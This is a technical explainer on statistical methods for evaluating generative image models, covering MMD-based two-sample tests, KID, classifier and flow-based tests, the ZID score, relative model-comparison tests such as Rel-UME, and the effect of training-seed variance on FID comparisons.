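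For trained generators, Chamfer distance gives more plausible rankings than precision and recall. IMM, a model that can generate an image in one to eight steps, should improve with more steps. Its Chamfer-Coverage improves with each increase, from 59.99 to 54.89, while its recall is 0.38 at one step, 0.45 at two and 0.44 at eight. StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, 2.09 and 1.92, but DiT has a much better Chamfer-Coverage, 53.91 against 62.56. Recall also favours DiT here, 0.35 against 0.18. The evidence for these rankings is researchers' expectations and sample images, not human ratings.

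Each of these evaluations used three fresh sets of 100,000 generated images, and the results barely varied. DiT's Chamfer-Coverage is only 0.18 better than that of Priming-L, a one-step model, but the standard deviation was at most 0.01 for both. Even so, Chamfer distance has no rule for how large a difference must be before chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

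## How does a statistical test judge a model from its samples?

A two-sample test compares a set of real examples with a set of generated ones and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This gives a rule for judging the difference, which Chamfer distance, FID and the precision and recall measures lack. The test in the first section only counted samples on each side of zero, so it could never detect Model B. A more useful statistic responds to any difference between two distributions, including differences the tester didn't think of.

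### Comparing average similarities

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the width σ controls how fast it falls. Let x and x′ be independent draws from the data distribution R, and y and y′ independent draws from the model P. Then

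MMD²(R, P) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity between two real examples and between two generated ones. The last is the average similarity between a real example and a generated one, counted twice. If P equals R, all three averages are the same and the result is zero. Yamada, Wu and colleagues (2018) note in *Post Selection Inference with Incomplete Maximum Mean Discrepancy Estimator* that for a large class of kernels, called characteristic, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is one.

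For the running example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives:

| | Similarity of two samples from the model | Similarity of a sample and a data point | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data R | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0 |
| Model A (one mode missing) | 0.577 | 0.289 | 0.288 |
| Model B (one wide Gaussian) | 0.218 | 0.198 | 0.111 |
| Model C (wrong proportions) | 0.474 | 0.289 | 0.184 |

Two data points share a mode only half the time, while two samples from Model A always do, so A's samples are twice as similar to each other as data points are. Model B had a perfect FID, but it clearly differs from the data in this comparison, because many of its samples fall between the modes and are therefore unlike both each other and the data.

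In practice the tester has m real examples and n generated ones, and replaces each expectation with an average over pairs:

MMD²ᵤ = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j, because a point's similarity to itself is always 1 and would inflate the average. This makes the estimate, unlike FID, unbiased, so on average it equals the true MMD² at any sample size. When the distributions are close, the true MMD² is near zero, so small negative estimates are normal.

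### Where two distributions differ

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from a second way to define the same quantity. For any function f, one can compare its average over the data with its average over the model's samples. The MMD is the largest gap that any function in a family set by the kernel can produce, once the functions are limited to a fixed size. The function that produces the largest gap is the witness function. Up to a constant factor, it is

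f(x) = E_R[k(x, r)] − E_P[k(x, p)]

where r is a data point and p is a sample from the model. This is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the model's samples. It is positive where the model puts too little probability and negative where it puts too much.

For Model A, f is 0.35 at −3, where the mode is missing, and −0.35 at 3. For Model C, f has the same pattern but a smaller height, 0.28. For Model B, f is −0.23 at 0, in the gap that B wrongly fills, and 0.15 at each of the two modes. It turns slightly negative again beyond about 5 in either direction, where B's tails are too heavy. With images, one can sort the examples by f. The real images with the highest values show what the model produces too rarely, and the generated images with the lowest values show what it produces too often.

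### From a statistic to a p-value

An MMD² of 0.288 means little without knowing how large the estimate would be for two samples from the same distribution. A permutation test estimates this from the samples. If the real and generated examples come from one distribution, every other way of assigning the labels "real" and "generated" to them was as likely as the actual one.

Suppose we have ten real examples and ten samples from Model A. To keep the arithmetic short, let every point sit exactly at the centre of its mode. The real examples are then five points at −3 and five at 3, and the generated ones are ten points at 3. The test has four steps:

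1. Compute the statistic for the actual labels. Here MMD²ᵤ is 0.444.
2. Pool the twenty points and discard the labels. The pool has five points at −3 and fifteen at 3.
3. Deal the pool at random into two groups of ten and compute the statistic again. If the five left-hand points split three and two, it is −0.062. If they split four and one, it is 0.107.
4. Repeat this for many deals. The p-value is the share of deals with a statistic at least as large as the one in step 1.

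This example is small enough to count every deal. There are 184,756 ways to choose the first group, and 6,006 of them put all five left-hand points in the same group. Only those give a statistic of at least 0.444, so the p-value is 6,006/184,756, or 0.033, and the test rejects equality at the 0.05 level.

Larger samples have too many deals to count, so the tester draws a random set of B, often 499, and uses

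p = (1 + number of deals with a statistic at least as large) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the original labels, which were as likely as any other arrangement. With 499 deals, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/500, or 0.002.

The argument relies only on the labels being interchangeable under the null hypothesis. It holds for any sample size and any statistic, so a permutation test can also turn FID or coverage into a test with a known false-alarm rate. The choice of statistic affects only the test's power. A test run on embeddings still can't detect differences that the network discards.

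### Kernel Inception Distance

Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) in 2018. It is the unbiased MMD² estimate on Inception embeddings, with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of corresponding features and d is the number of features, 2,048. KID avoids FID's bias at small sample sizes, and there is no width to choose.

The cubic kernel is not characteristic. The cube expands into products of at most three features, so KID compares only the means, the variances and covariances, and the third-order averages that capture skew. As Chen points out, different distributions that agree on all of these have a KID of zero. In the running example, the one-dimensional version of this kernel gives an MMD² of 1,323 for Model A, 847 for Model C and exactly 0 for Model B. Model B has the same mean and variance as the data, and the third-order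 averages also match because both distributions are symmetric around 0.

KID, like FID, failed to distinguish Chen's bimodal imitation of the CIFAR-10 embeddings from the real ones. The imitation's KID was −0.0003, lower than the 0.0001 between two sets of real images. KID is also weak at detecting changes in spread. With 1,000 samples in 100 dimensions, a 5% contraction towards the mean raised KID's rejection rate to only 8%, compared with 75% for FID.

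### Training a classifier to find the difference

A kernel's user must decide in advance what counts as similar. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's classifier two-sample test (2017) learns the relevant features from the samples instead. The tester labels the real examples 0 and the generated ones 1, trains a classifier on half of the pooled data, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are equal, no classifier can do better than guessing on average. With 100 held-out points, 59 or more correct answers would happen by chance only 4.4% of the time.

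The best possible classifier would reach 75% accuracy on Model A against the data and about 70% on each of Models B and C, so 100 held-out points would usually be enough to distinguish each model from the data. The difficulty is learning that classifier. In Chen's experiment with two of CIFAR-10's ten classes missing, even a perfect classifier would be right only 60% of the time, because only images from the missing classes can be identified with certainty as real. A test using a small network trained on 200 examples detected the missing classes 15% of the time, far less often than FID. Comparing the classifier's average confidence on the two sets, instead of counting correct answers, usually gives the test somewhat more power.

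A classifier can also show where the model and the data differ, as the witness function does. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, train one whose output estimates log(q(x)/p(x)), the log ratio of the two densities at x. The output is near zero where the model and the data agree. They developed the method for particle physics, where a generative model may replace a computationally intensive simulation of collisions and researchers need to know which kinds of event it gets wrong.

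### Tests built on flow models

Three papers from 2026 base their statistic on flow matching, a common way to train image generators. In flow matching, a point moves in a straight line from a random real example x to a random generated example y. A network learns the average displacement y − x over all pairs whose lines pass through a given point at a given time. If R and P are equal, swapping x and y gives an equally likely pair with the same midpoint and the opposite displacement, so the average displacement at each midpoint is zero.

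With Model A, a line whose midpoint is near 0 nearly always runs from a data point near −3 to a sample near 3, so the average displacement is about +6. If the model were perfect, half of these lines would run from near 3 to near −3, and the average displacement would be about 0.

*Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a network on half of the pairs to predict this displacement at points along the line. It then scores each held-out pair by how well the prediction agrees with the pair's actual displacement, and averages the scores. Swapping the two members of a pair reverses the sign of its score. Under the null hypothesis both orders are equally likely, so flipping signs at random gives a p-value, just as shuffling labels does in a permutation test. In the version with the most power on images, training directly maximises the average score divided by its standard deviation.

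Each trial compared 1,000 real images with 1,000 images from one of four generators trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of trials in which each test rejected equality of the real and generated distributions at the 0.05 level.

| Generator | FID | Zero-flow test | MMD with many kernels | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL (a GAN) | 6.29 | 36% | 18% | 13% |
| ScoreSDE (diffusion) | 6.48 | 32% | 17% | 7% |
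| Rectified flow | 7.38 | 40% | 27% | 6% |
| MeanFlow (one-step) | 7.48 | 60% | 79% | 8% |

StyleGAN-XL had the best FID, yet its images were easier to tell from real ones than ScoreSDE's in all eight tests. In five of them, the gap was more than twice its standard error. No test was the most powerful in every case. The MMD test was more powerful than the zero-flow test on MeanFlow, perhaps because the MMD test needs no training and could use every image.

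A flow-based test can avoid training as well. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (English, Fukumizu and Suzuki, 2026) blends every real example with every generated one and adds noise. If the real and generated examples come from the same distribution, a blend that is 90% real and 10% generated should have the same distribution as one that is 10% real and 90% generated. Both blends have distributions that are explicit mixtures over all the pairs, so the test can calculate their densities, measure the divergence between them, and get a p-value by permutation.

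They also measured how well tests detect missing digits. They compared a sample of 200 handwritten digits of all ten kinds with a sample of 200 that left out some kinds. They shrank the images to 7 by 7 pixels and used no embedding.

| Digits missing | Blending test | MMD with many kernels | MMD with one kernel | Classifier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 25% | 97% |
| 4 | 99% | 93% | 16% | 79% |
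| 3 | 77% | 62% | 8% | 43% |
| 2 | 41% | 31% | 5% | 24% |
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 7% | 9% |

With 200 images, a model that never generates an eight would pass all of these tests about nine times in ten. The single-kernel column uses a standard rule of thumb for the kernel's width, and its poor results show how much the choice of kernel matters. A later section covers how to choose one.

The third method, from *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026), trains two denoisers, networks that remove noise from an example, one on half of the first sample and the other on half of the second. It adds noise to each held-out example, runs both denoisers on it, and records the difference between their squared errors as a score. If the second sample came from a model that had dropped a mode, the denoiser trained on that sample would do badly on real examples from the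 mode. The test statistic is the difference between the average scores of the held-out examples from the two samples. A permutation test reshuffles these scores without recomputing them.

The statistic is built from one score per example, so the tester can also see which examples contributed most to a rejection. One benchmark uses ten-dimensional mixtures that differ only in how two coordinates are correlated. With 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples from each distribution, the better of two denoiser versions had 50% power, compared with 46% for the best existing method, a classifier test. A variant whose networks predict how the noisy example changes with the noise level, instead of predicting the clean example, reached 68%.

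### Too much spread or too little

Like FID, MMD stays the same if you swap the model and the data, so it doesn't show whether a model has too little variety or too much. The average similarities used to compute it do show this. Two samples from Model A have an average similarity of 0.577, compared with 0.289 for two data points, so A's samples are too concentrated. Model B's average is 0.218, so its samples are too spread out.

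Chen's ZID, introduced in August 2026, uses both the sum and the difference of these two within-group similarities. The sum, suitably weighted, carries the same information as MMD. The difference helps most in high dimensions. If a model is slightly too narrow, the similarity among its samples rises above the average for the pooled set, while the similarity among the data falls below it. The two changes largely cancel in the sum but add up in the difference.

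ZID computes the sum and the difference for three kinds of similarity: a Gaussian kernel as wide as the median distance between points, a much narrower Gaussian kernel, and a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours and gives closer neighbours more weight. This makes six numbers, which ZID standardises by their mean and variance under random relabelling. Each then gets a value r, the probability that a standard normal variable would lie further from zero. With the six values sorted from smallest to largest, the ZID score is

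−ln( min over i of 6 · r₍ᵢ₎ / i )

One extreme number is enough to produce a high score, and several moderate ones together raise the score more than any one of them would alone. To get the p-value, Chen recomputes the whole score after each permutation, which accounts for the overlap between the six numbers. When both samples were real images, the test rejected equality 4.8% of the time at the 0.05 level, about as often as it should.

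ZID also reports a direction, negative if the model's samples have too little spread and positive if they have too much, but only when the differences are significant as a group and the clear ones have the same sign. Otherwise it reports a conflict or no direction. Model B shows how a conflict can arise. With a kernel of width 1, B's samples are less similar to each other than the data are, but with a width of 4 they are slightly more similar (0.667 against 0.645), because B has no gap in the middle.

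Chen compared ZID with twelve other measures on eight artificial faults in CIFAR-10 embeddings. ZID had at least 70% power against every fault, while each of the others had 8% or less against at least one. Specialised measures often did better on the fault that suited them. For example, ZID detected the two missing classes 85% of the time, less often than KID (88%) or FID. Chen designed both the test and the faults, which may have favoured ZID.

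Chen then tried ZID on a diffusion model, DiT-XL/2, while raising its guidance. Guidance pushes each denoising step further towards the requested class, which makes images cleaner but less varied. For each of six ImageNet classes, Chen compared 500 generated images with 500 real ones at four guidance levels. These are the results for one class:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall | ZID's signed readout |
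|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 | +41 (too spread out) |
| 2 | 20.2 | 0.89 | 0.64 | −50 (too concentrated) |
| 4 | 27.7 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −100 (too concentrated) |
| 8 | 38.4 | 0.70 | 0.07 | −148 (too concentrated) |

FID is nearly the same at guidance 1 and guidance 8, although the model fails in opposite ways. At guidance 1 it produces many images unlike any real photograph of the class, and at guidance 8 it produces only a narrow range of images. The signed readout distinguishes the two failures, and it changed sign between guidance 1 and guidance 2 in all six classes. Precision and recall together also distinguish them, but recall alone would make guidance 1 look best.

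A second model, SiT-XL/2, showed a similar pattern, with too much spread at 1 and too little at 4, 8 and 16 in every class. At 2, five classes had too little spread and ZID gave no direction for the sixth. The results are less clear for some other generators. A small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 had too little spread with 5 denoising steps, but the signs conflicted at 15 and 25 steps.

### Why equality tests reject almost every model

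In the DiT experiment, ZID rejected equality for every class at every guidance level, even the best one. Each p-value was 0.002, the smallest possible with 499 permutations. Tests usually reject equality when the samples are large enough. Yamada and colleagues tested GANs trained on CIFAR-10 with MMD and rejected equality for every one.

Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe the experiment in more detail in *Selecting the Best in GANs Family*. They took 5,000 images from each of seven GANs and computed embeddings with ResNet, an image classifier. To save time, they estimated MMD² from a random subset of pairs, which also makes the estimate approximately normal. They then tested the GAN with the lowest MMD, correcting for having picked the best of seven. As a check, they replaced the GAN with real CIFAR-10 images. Over 1,000 runs the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should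 be when the null hypothesis is true, so the rejections were not a fault of the test.

Even real photographs can fail a statistical test. Researchers collected the new images in CIFAR-10.1 to reproduce CIFAR-10 as closely as they could, but Wang and colleagues' test detected a difference between the two sets in 99.5% of trials.

Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, explain why a test will eventually reject an inexact model if it has enough data. Let D be the KL divergence from the data to the model, KL(R‖P), in nats. Each new data point adds D, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the model, so N points add N × D on average. If the model were exact, the evidence would fluctuate by about 1. A discrepancy of D therefore becomes detectable at about 1/D test samples.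 Models B and C, with divergences of 0.46 and 0.51 nats, would need only a handful of samples to be rejected.

D is never exactly zero for a model fitted to a finite training set, even if the model has exactly the right form and the training finds the best fit. Each parameter that the data can determine ends up slightly wrong. Badaracco and colleagues show that each one adds 1/(2N_train) nats to the expected divergence, where N_train is the number of training examples. A parameter that is hard to estimate will be further off, but an error in it also changes the distribution less, and the two effects cancel. With K such parameters, the expected divergence is

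D ≈ K / (2 N_train)

A model with 10,000 identifiable parameters and 1 million training examples has an expected D of 10,000/2,000,000, or 0.005 nats. The discrepancy therefore becomes detectable at about 200 test samples, or 100 by Badaracco and colleagues' rounder version of the rule. The constants are loose, but a model that is as good as its training data allow can fail a test that uses thousands of times fewer examples than it was trained on.

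The figure of 200 samples is for the best possible test, which already knows the true distribution. Real tests have to search for the difference, so they need more. A statistic with J degrees of freedom, roughly the number of separate kinds of deviation it looks for, needs about √(J/2) times as many, which is 3,200 in this example if J is 500. The formula also requires K to be small compared with N_train, so one can't simply set K to the number of weights in a large neural network, many of which are redundant. The model has a second source of error if no setting of its parameters reproduces R exactly, because part of D then remains however much training data there is.

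Cappelli and colleagues showed how sample size affects a test's result. They trained a flow on 500,000 points from a mixture of three Gaussians in four dimensions, then compared different numbers of its samples with 100,000 real points. For the same model, their median results, converted to p-values, were about 0.35 with 5,000 generated points, 0.03 with 10,000, 0.0001 with 20,000 and one in a billion with 40,000. A p-value from an equality test therefore depends on the number of samples as well as on the model, and a tiny p-value doesn't mean that the model is bad.

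Badaracco and colleagues propose testing a weaker hypothesis, that the data fit the model to within the error expected from its finite training set. They use mixtures of Gaussians, whose parameter uncertainty they can calculate, and let the parameters move within that uncertainty before measuring the remaining misfit. To find how much misfit chance alone produces, they refit the model to 100 simulated datasets. In two dimensions, with 100,000 training points, the ordinary test's median p-value was near zero by 100,000 test points, although the model was about as good as the training data allowed. The new test was still correctly calibrated at 200,000. On four-dimensional embeddings of particle collisions, it remained valid up to about 20,000 test points, roughly ten times as many as the ordinary test. The method doesn't yet extend to image generators, because the number of parameters in a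 Gaussian mixture grows quickly with dimension and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the uncertainty of a large neural network.

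## How can two imperfect models be compared?

An equality test is little help in choosing between two models, because with enough samples it rejects almost every model. In the last section's guidance experiment, Chen's test gave the same p-value at every guidance level.

A more useful question is which of two models, P or Q, is closer to the data distribution R when neither equals it. A relative goodness-of-fit test addresses this question. The answer depends on how we measure closeness. In the running example, Model B (one wide Gaussian) is slightly closer to the data than Model C (wrong proportions) by KL divergence and much closer by FID, but C's samples look far more realistic. A test can show whether a difference on the chosen measure is larger than chance would produce, but it can't show which measure is right.

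### The relative MMD test

Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity for Model Selection in Generative Models*, built such a test on the MMD. The hypotheses are:

- Null: MMD(R, P) ≤ MMD(R, Q), so P is at least as close to the data as Q.
- Alternative: MMD(R, P) > MMD(R, Q), so Q is closer.

Shuffling labels can give a p-value for a test of whether two distributions are equal, but not for a test of whether two models are equally far from the data. Shuffling the labels on P's and Q's samples simulates the case where P and Q are the same distribution, and two models can be equally far from the data without being the same, as with Model A, N(3, 1), and its mirror image, N(−3, 1). *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) likewise notes that labels are not interchangeable when the null hypothesis allows two distributions to differ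 by a set tolerance.

Bounliphone and colleagues therefore worked out how the two estimates vary together. Let M_P stand for MMD²(R, P) and M̂_P for its unbiased estimate from n samples of each distribution, and likewise for Q. As n grows,

√n · (M̂_P − M_P, M̂_Q − M_Q) → N(0, Σ)

where Σ is a 2 × 2 matrix. Its diagonal holds the variances of the two estimates, and the other entries hold their covariance. The limit is normal because each estimate behaves like an average of many independent contributions, one per sample. If a model equals the data exactly, those contributions vanish and what remains is not normal. The test therefore assumes that both models are wrong, which is a safe assumption for nearly any generative model.

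If s_P and s_Q are the standard errors of the two estimates and ρ is their correlation, the p-value is

p = Φ( −(M̂_P − M̂_Q) / √(s_P² + s_Q² − 2ρ s_P s_Q) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This formula treats the two models as equally far from the data. If P is actually closer, false alarms are rarer than the significance level.

### Why both models should face the same data

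The correlation ρ comes from measuring both models against the same reference sample. Suppose that the estimated squared MMDs are 0.020 for P and 0.016 for Q, each with a standard error of 0.003, and that their correlation is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.003² + 0.003² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.003²) ≈ 0.0019

The difference of 0.004 is then 2.1 standard errors, and p is about 0.018. Someone who ignored the correlation would get a standard error of 0.0042 and a p-value of 0.17, and would conclude that the data can't separate the models.

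The estimates move together because an unrepresentative reference sample affects both. For example, Model A misses the left mode and Model C puts only 10% of its probability there. With a kernel of width 1, their squared MMDs are 0.288 and 0.184. If 55 out of 100 data points happen to come from the left mode instead of 50, these rise to about 0.348 and 0.233. The increases are about 0.06 and 0.05, but the gap between the models grows only from 0.104 to 0.115.

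For these two models, ρ is about 0.8. With 100 samples from each distribution, the test finds C closer than A about 90% of the time. With a separate reference sample of 100 points for each model, it would do so about 35% of the time. In a simulation with two-dimensional Gaussians, Bounliphone and colleagues also found that their test had more power than one that split the reference sample in two.

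The gain depends on the models having similar faults. A surplus of data points on the left makes C look worse but hardly changes B's score, because B splits its samples evenly. The correlation between the two scores is therefore about zero, and the test needs about 500 samples from each distribution to conclude 80% of the time that B is closer to the data.

### Autoencoders with more or less training data

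Bounliphone and colleagues first tried the test on a case where they knew which model should be better. They trained two variational autoencoders on handwritten digits, giving one 1,500 images and varying the number for the other, and compared samples from both with 15,000 held-out digits. They repeated the experiment several times because a small training set can be unusually good or bad by chance. The test generally favoured the autoencoder with more training data, and it did the same on a set of face photographs. A digit classifier was also generally more accurate when it used the internal representations of the autoencoder with more training data.

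They also compared a reference autoencoder, which had 400 hidden units and 20 latent variables (the random inputs it turns into an image), with five alternative architectures. The table shows which model the test favoured and each model's lower bound on the log-likelihood of separate test images, in nats (higher is better).

| Alternative: hidden units, latent variables | Test favoured | Bound, alternative | Bound, reference |
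|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 5 | Reference | −126 | −97 |
| 200, 20 | Reference | −115 | −105 |
| 400, 50 | Alternative | −99.6 | −123.4 |
| 800, 20 | Alternative | −111 | −115 |
| 800, 50 | Alternative | −101 | −103 |

The test agreed with the likelihood bound all five times. But the last column describes the same architecture in every row, and its bound ranges from −97 to −123. Bounliphone and colleagues retrained it on a different subset of digits for each comparison, which changed its bound by more than the gap between the two models in four of the five rows. A significant result therefore shows that one trained network is closer to the data than another, but it doesn't show that the architecture is better, especially in the last two rows, where the models differ by 4 nats or less.

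A larger experiment compared 48 versions of a generator trained to minimise the MMD, in pairs, to judge four design choices. The test was inconclusive in only 65 of 2,240 comparisons. For three of the choices, it usually favoured the option with the higher average likelihood. For the fourth, the number of autoencoder layers, it favoured fewer layers 324 times and more layers 231 times, but the average likelihood was slightly higher with more layers. The error bars on those likelihoods were much larger than the difference, so neither result is strong evidence.

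### Comparing models at chosen points

The relative MMD test compares the models only on the whole distribution, so it doesn't show whether one model generates better 3s and the other better 6s. It is also slow for large samples, because doubling the number of samples quadruples the number of pairwise similarities it needs. With 2,000 samples from each of R, P and Q, it needs about 14 million.

Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues (2018), in *Informative Features for Model Comparison*, addressed both problems with a test called Rel-UME (UME stands for unnormalized mean embeddings). It starts from the witness function of the last section, which shows where a model puts too much or too little probability. The MMD sums up this function over the whole space. Rel-UME checks it only at J chosen points, the test locations v₁ to v_J, and averages the squares:

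U²(P, R) = (1/J) · Σ f_P(v_j)²

Here f_P is the witness function for model P. With 40 locations and the same 2,000 samples, this requires computing 240,000 similarities, and the number grows only in proportion to the sample size. In Jitkrittum and colleagues' comparisons, Rel-UME ran about ten times faster than the relative MMD test.

The test statistic is the difference between the estimates of U²(P, R) and U²(Q, R). This difference is asymptotically normal if P, Q and R all differ. If it is large enough relative to its standard error, the tester rejects the null hypothesis that P is at least as close to R as Q is. Jitkrittum and colleagues also built a version for models with a known density, which the next section covers.

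In the running example, with a kernel of width 1, the squared witness function at three possible locations is:

| Test location | Model A (one mode missing) | Model B (one wide Gaussian) | Model C (wrong proportions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.080 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.052 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.080 |

With a test location near 0, where B wrongly puts samples, Rel-UME would find that C is closer to the data than B. With a location at either mode, it would find the opposite. Both results are correct, because each applies only to the region around its location. Jitkrittum and colleagues stress that the result always depends on the locations, and that the relative MMD test depends on its kernel in the same way.

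A tester with a specific question can choose the locations by hand, for example using real photographs of smiling people to find out which model draws better smiling faces. Otherwise, a program can search for the locations and kernel that give the test the most power, by making the estimated difference as large as possible relative to its standard deviation. The search must use separate data, because a location chosen for showing a large difference in one sample will exaggerate the difference in that sample. In their simulations, Jitkrittum and colleagues set aside 20% of the data for the search. If the test rejects, the chosen locations show where Q fits better, but if it doesn't, they may be meaningless.

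Checking a few locations helps most when the models differ in a few places. In one simulation, each distribution had four small clusters arranged in a grid, and the models differed only in the details of the clusters. Rel-UME had more power than the relative MMD test at every sample size, and its power increased greatly when it used five locations instead of one. The relative MMD test did poorly because it set its kernel width by a rule of thumb, the median distance between sample points, which here reflected the distance between clusters. In another simulation, where the difference was probably spread thinly over the whole space, the relative MMD test had more power.

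### Which digits improved

Jitkrittum and colleagues used the locations to see what changed as a GAN learned to draw handwritten digits. P was the GAN after 15 passes through the training data, and Q was the same GAN after 17. For each digit from 0 to 9, they took 40 real images of that digit as test locations and compared 2,000 samples from each model with 2,000 real digits. The kernel used features from a digit classifier, and they repeated the procedure 200 times with new samples and new locations.

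The later model was usually better at 6s, and the earlier one was usually better at 3s and 9s. For the other digits, the differences were centred around zero. Both models produced the ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so the differences probably came from how the GAN drew the digits rather than how often it drew them. An overall score would have combined the gain on 6s with the losses on 3s and 9s.

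These results are estimated differences divided by their standard deviations, not the outcomes of ten separate tests. As a check, Jitkrittum and colleagues compared a GAN with itself, and the values were centred around zero for every digit. In another comparison, one type of GAN outperformed another on all ten digits after the same amount of training.

A simpler check of the locations used real photographs. P was a mixture of aeroplanes and cats, while Q and the data were both mixtures of cars and cats. The comparison strongly favoured Q when the locations were car photographs. The result was close to zero when they were cat photographs, because P and Q model cats equally well.

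### Smiling and non-smiling faces

To check how often each method gives a wrong result, Jitkrittum and colleagues needed models whose correct ranking they knew. They split celebrity photographs into smiling and non-smiling faces and trained a separate GAN on 84,822 images from each group. In each of five comparisons, P, Q and the reference were samples of 2,000 faces, either generated or real. All the methods used Inception embeddings.

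Rel-UME, the relative MMD test and a relative test based on KID used a significance level of 0.01. FID has no such threshold, so Q counted as closer to the reference whenever its FID was lower. The table shows how often Q came out closer under each method.

| P | Q | Reference | Rel-UME, 40 locations | Relative MMD | KID | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated smiling | Generated smiling | Real smiling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
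| Real smiling | Real smiling | Real smiling | 0% | 3% | 2% | 70% |
| Generated smiling | Generated non-smiling | Real smiling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Generated smiling | Generated non-smiling | Real non-smiling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Generated smiling | Generated non-smiling | Real, half of each | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, P and Q are separate samples from the same source, so neither is closer and every conclusion in favour of Q is false. Comparing FIDs wrongly favoured Q in 53% and 70% of trials. Each of those figures comes from only ten trials, since FID is slow to compute, so both are consistent with a coin toss. This is expected, because two estimates of the same quantity are almost never exactly equal, so comparing them almost always favours one model. The three tests wrongly favoured Q at or near their 1% rate, and the highest figure, 3%, is within the range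 of chance for 100 trials.

In the third and fourth rows, the correct answer is clear and every method found it, though Rel-UME needed enough locations. In the fourth row, it detected the better model 57% of the time with ten locations and 97% with twenty. In NIPS's reviews of *Informative Features for Model Comparison* (2018), one referee objected that KID and FID did as well as the new test in the last three rows. Another suggested varying the proportion of smiling faces in the reference, which would have made the comparisons harder. A third pointed out that more locations can raise the false alarms as well as the power, and asked how to choose the number. The experiment is good evidence that the tests control false verdicts, but it gives little evidence of how they would rank two similar generators.

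### Why a lower FID may not mean a better model

The coin-toss verdicts matter because most papers on image generation still compare two FIDs directly. A calibrated test for the difference is hard to build. Jitkrittum and colleagues considered shuffling P's and Q's samples, but found it too slow because each shuffle requires the square root of a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. As with the MMD, shuffling would also simulate identical models instead of equally distant ones. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (Gao, Sun and Su, 2025) describes the obstacles for Wasserstein distances, the family that FID comes from. The estimates are biased, and in high dimensions the bias shrinks very slowly as the sample grows. Statisticians also don't know how two models' distances vary together when both are measured against the same reference data. The relative MMD test depends on knowing this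 for MMDs.

Scores also vary by chance from one training run to the next, and drawing more images from each model doesn't remove that variation. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator, SiT-B/2, 25 times on ImageNet with different random seeds, and computed each network's FID ten times with fresh samples. The 250 values ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.44 between networks, about three times the 0.14 between repeated samples from one network.

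Three random choices during training caused most of this variation. When Dufour and colleagues varied one at a time, the standard deviation between networks was 0.34 for the noise that training adds to images, 0.29 for the initial weights and 0.22 for the order of the training images. When they kept all three fixed, tiny differences in the computers' arithmetic still made the networks' weights diverge, but the standard deviation was only 0.05.

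Larger models and longer training didn't reduce the relative spread in FID much; it stayed between about 1% and 2%. Tuning the guidance separately for each network and sample nearly halved the spread, to 0.67% of the average FID, but also changed which seeds were best. The rankings before and after tuning had a correlation of 0.73.

Dufour and colleagues recommend reporting results over several training seeds and treating any FID gap below about 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is low for comparing two single runs. It is roughly one standard deviation of a single run's FID, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is about 1.4 times as large. If the FIDs are roughly normal, two runs of the same recipe will differ by more than 1.3% almost half of the time. Keeping false verdicts to 5% requires a gap above about 1.2 FID points, or 3.5%. With five runs of each recipe,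 the standard error of the difference between their average FIDs falls to about 0.28 points, so a gap of around 0.6 would be enough.

With enough samples, a relative test such as Rel-UME can also show that one network is closer to the data than another, even if the difference is only due to a lucky random seed. Comparing two training recipes requires training several networks with each recipe and counting each network as one observation.

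### Choosing the direction and the kernel

The relative tests described so far are one-sided. The tester decides in advance to look for evidence that Q is closer, and if P is closer, the test fails to reject. A confidence interval for the difference in squared MMD can provide evidence for either model. In the example with squared MMDs of 0.020 and 0.016, the difference is 0.004, with a 95% interval from about 0.0003 to 0.0077. The whole interval is above zero, so Q is closer, whereas an interval entirely below zero would have favoured P. The interval's width also shows how precisely the difference is estimated.

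The choice of kernel is a harder problem, because it can change which model is closer. Take a milder version of Model C that has 30% of its samples on the left and 70% on the right, and compare it with Model B:

| Kernel width | MMD², Model B | MMD², milder Model C | Closer to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.046 | Milder Model C |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.048 | Model B |

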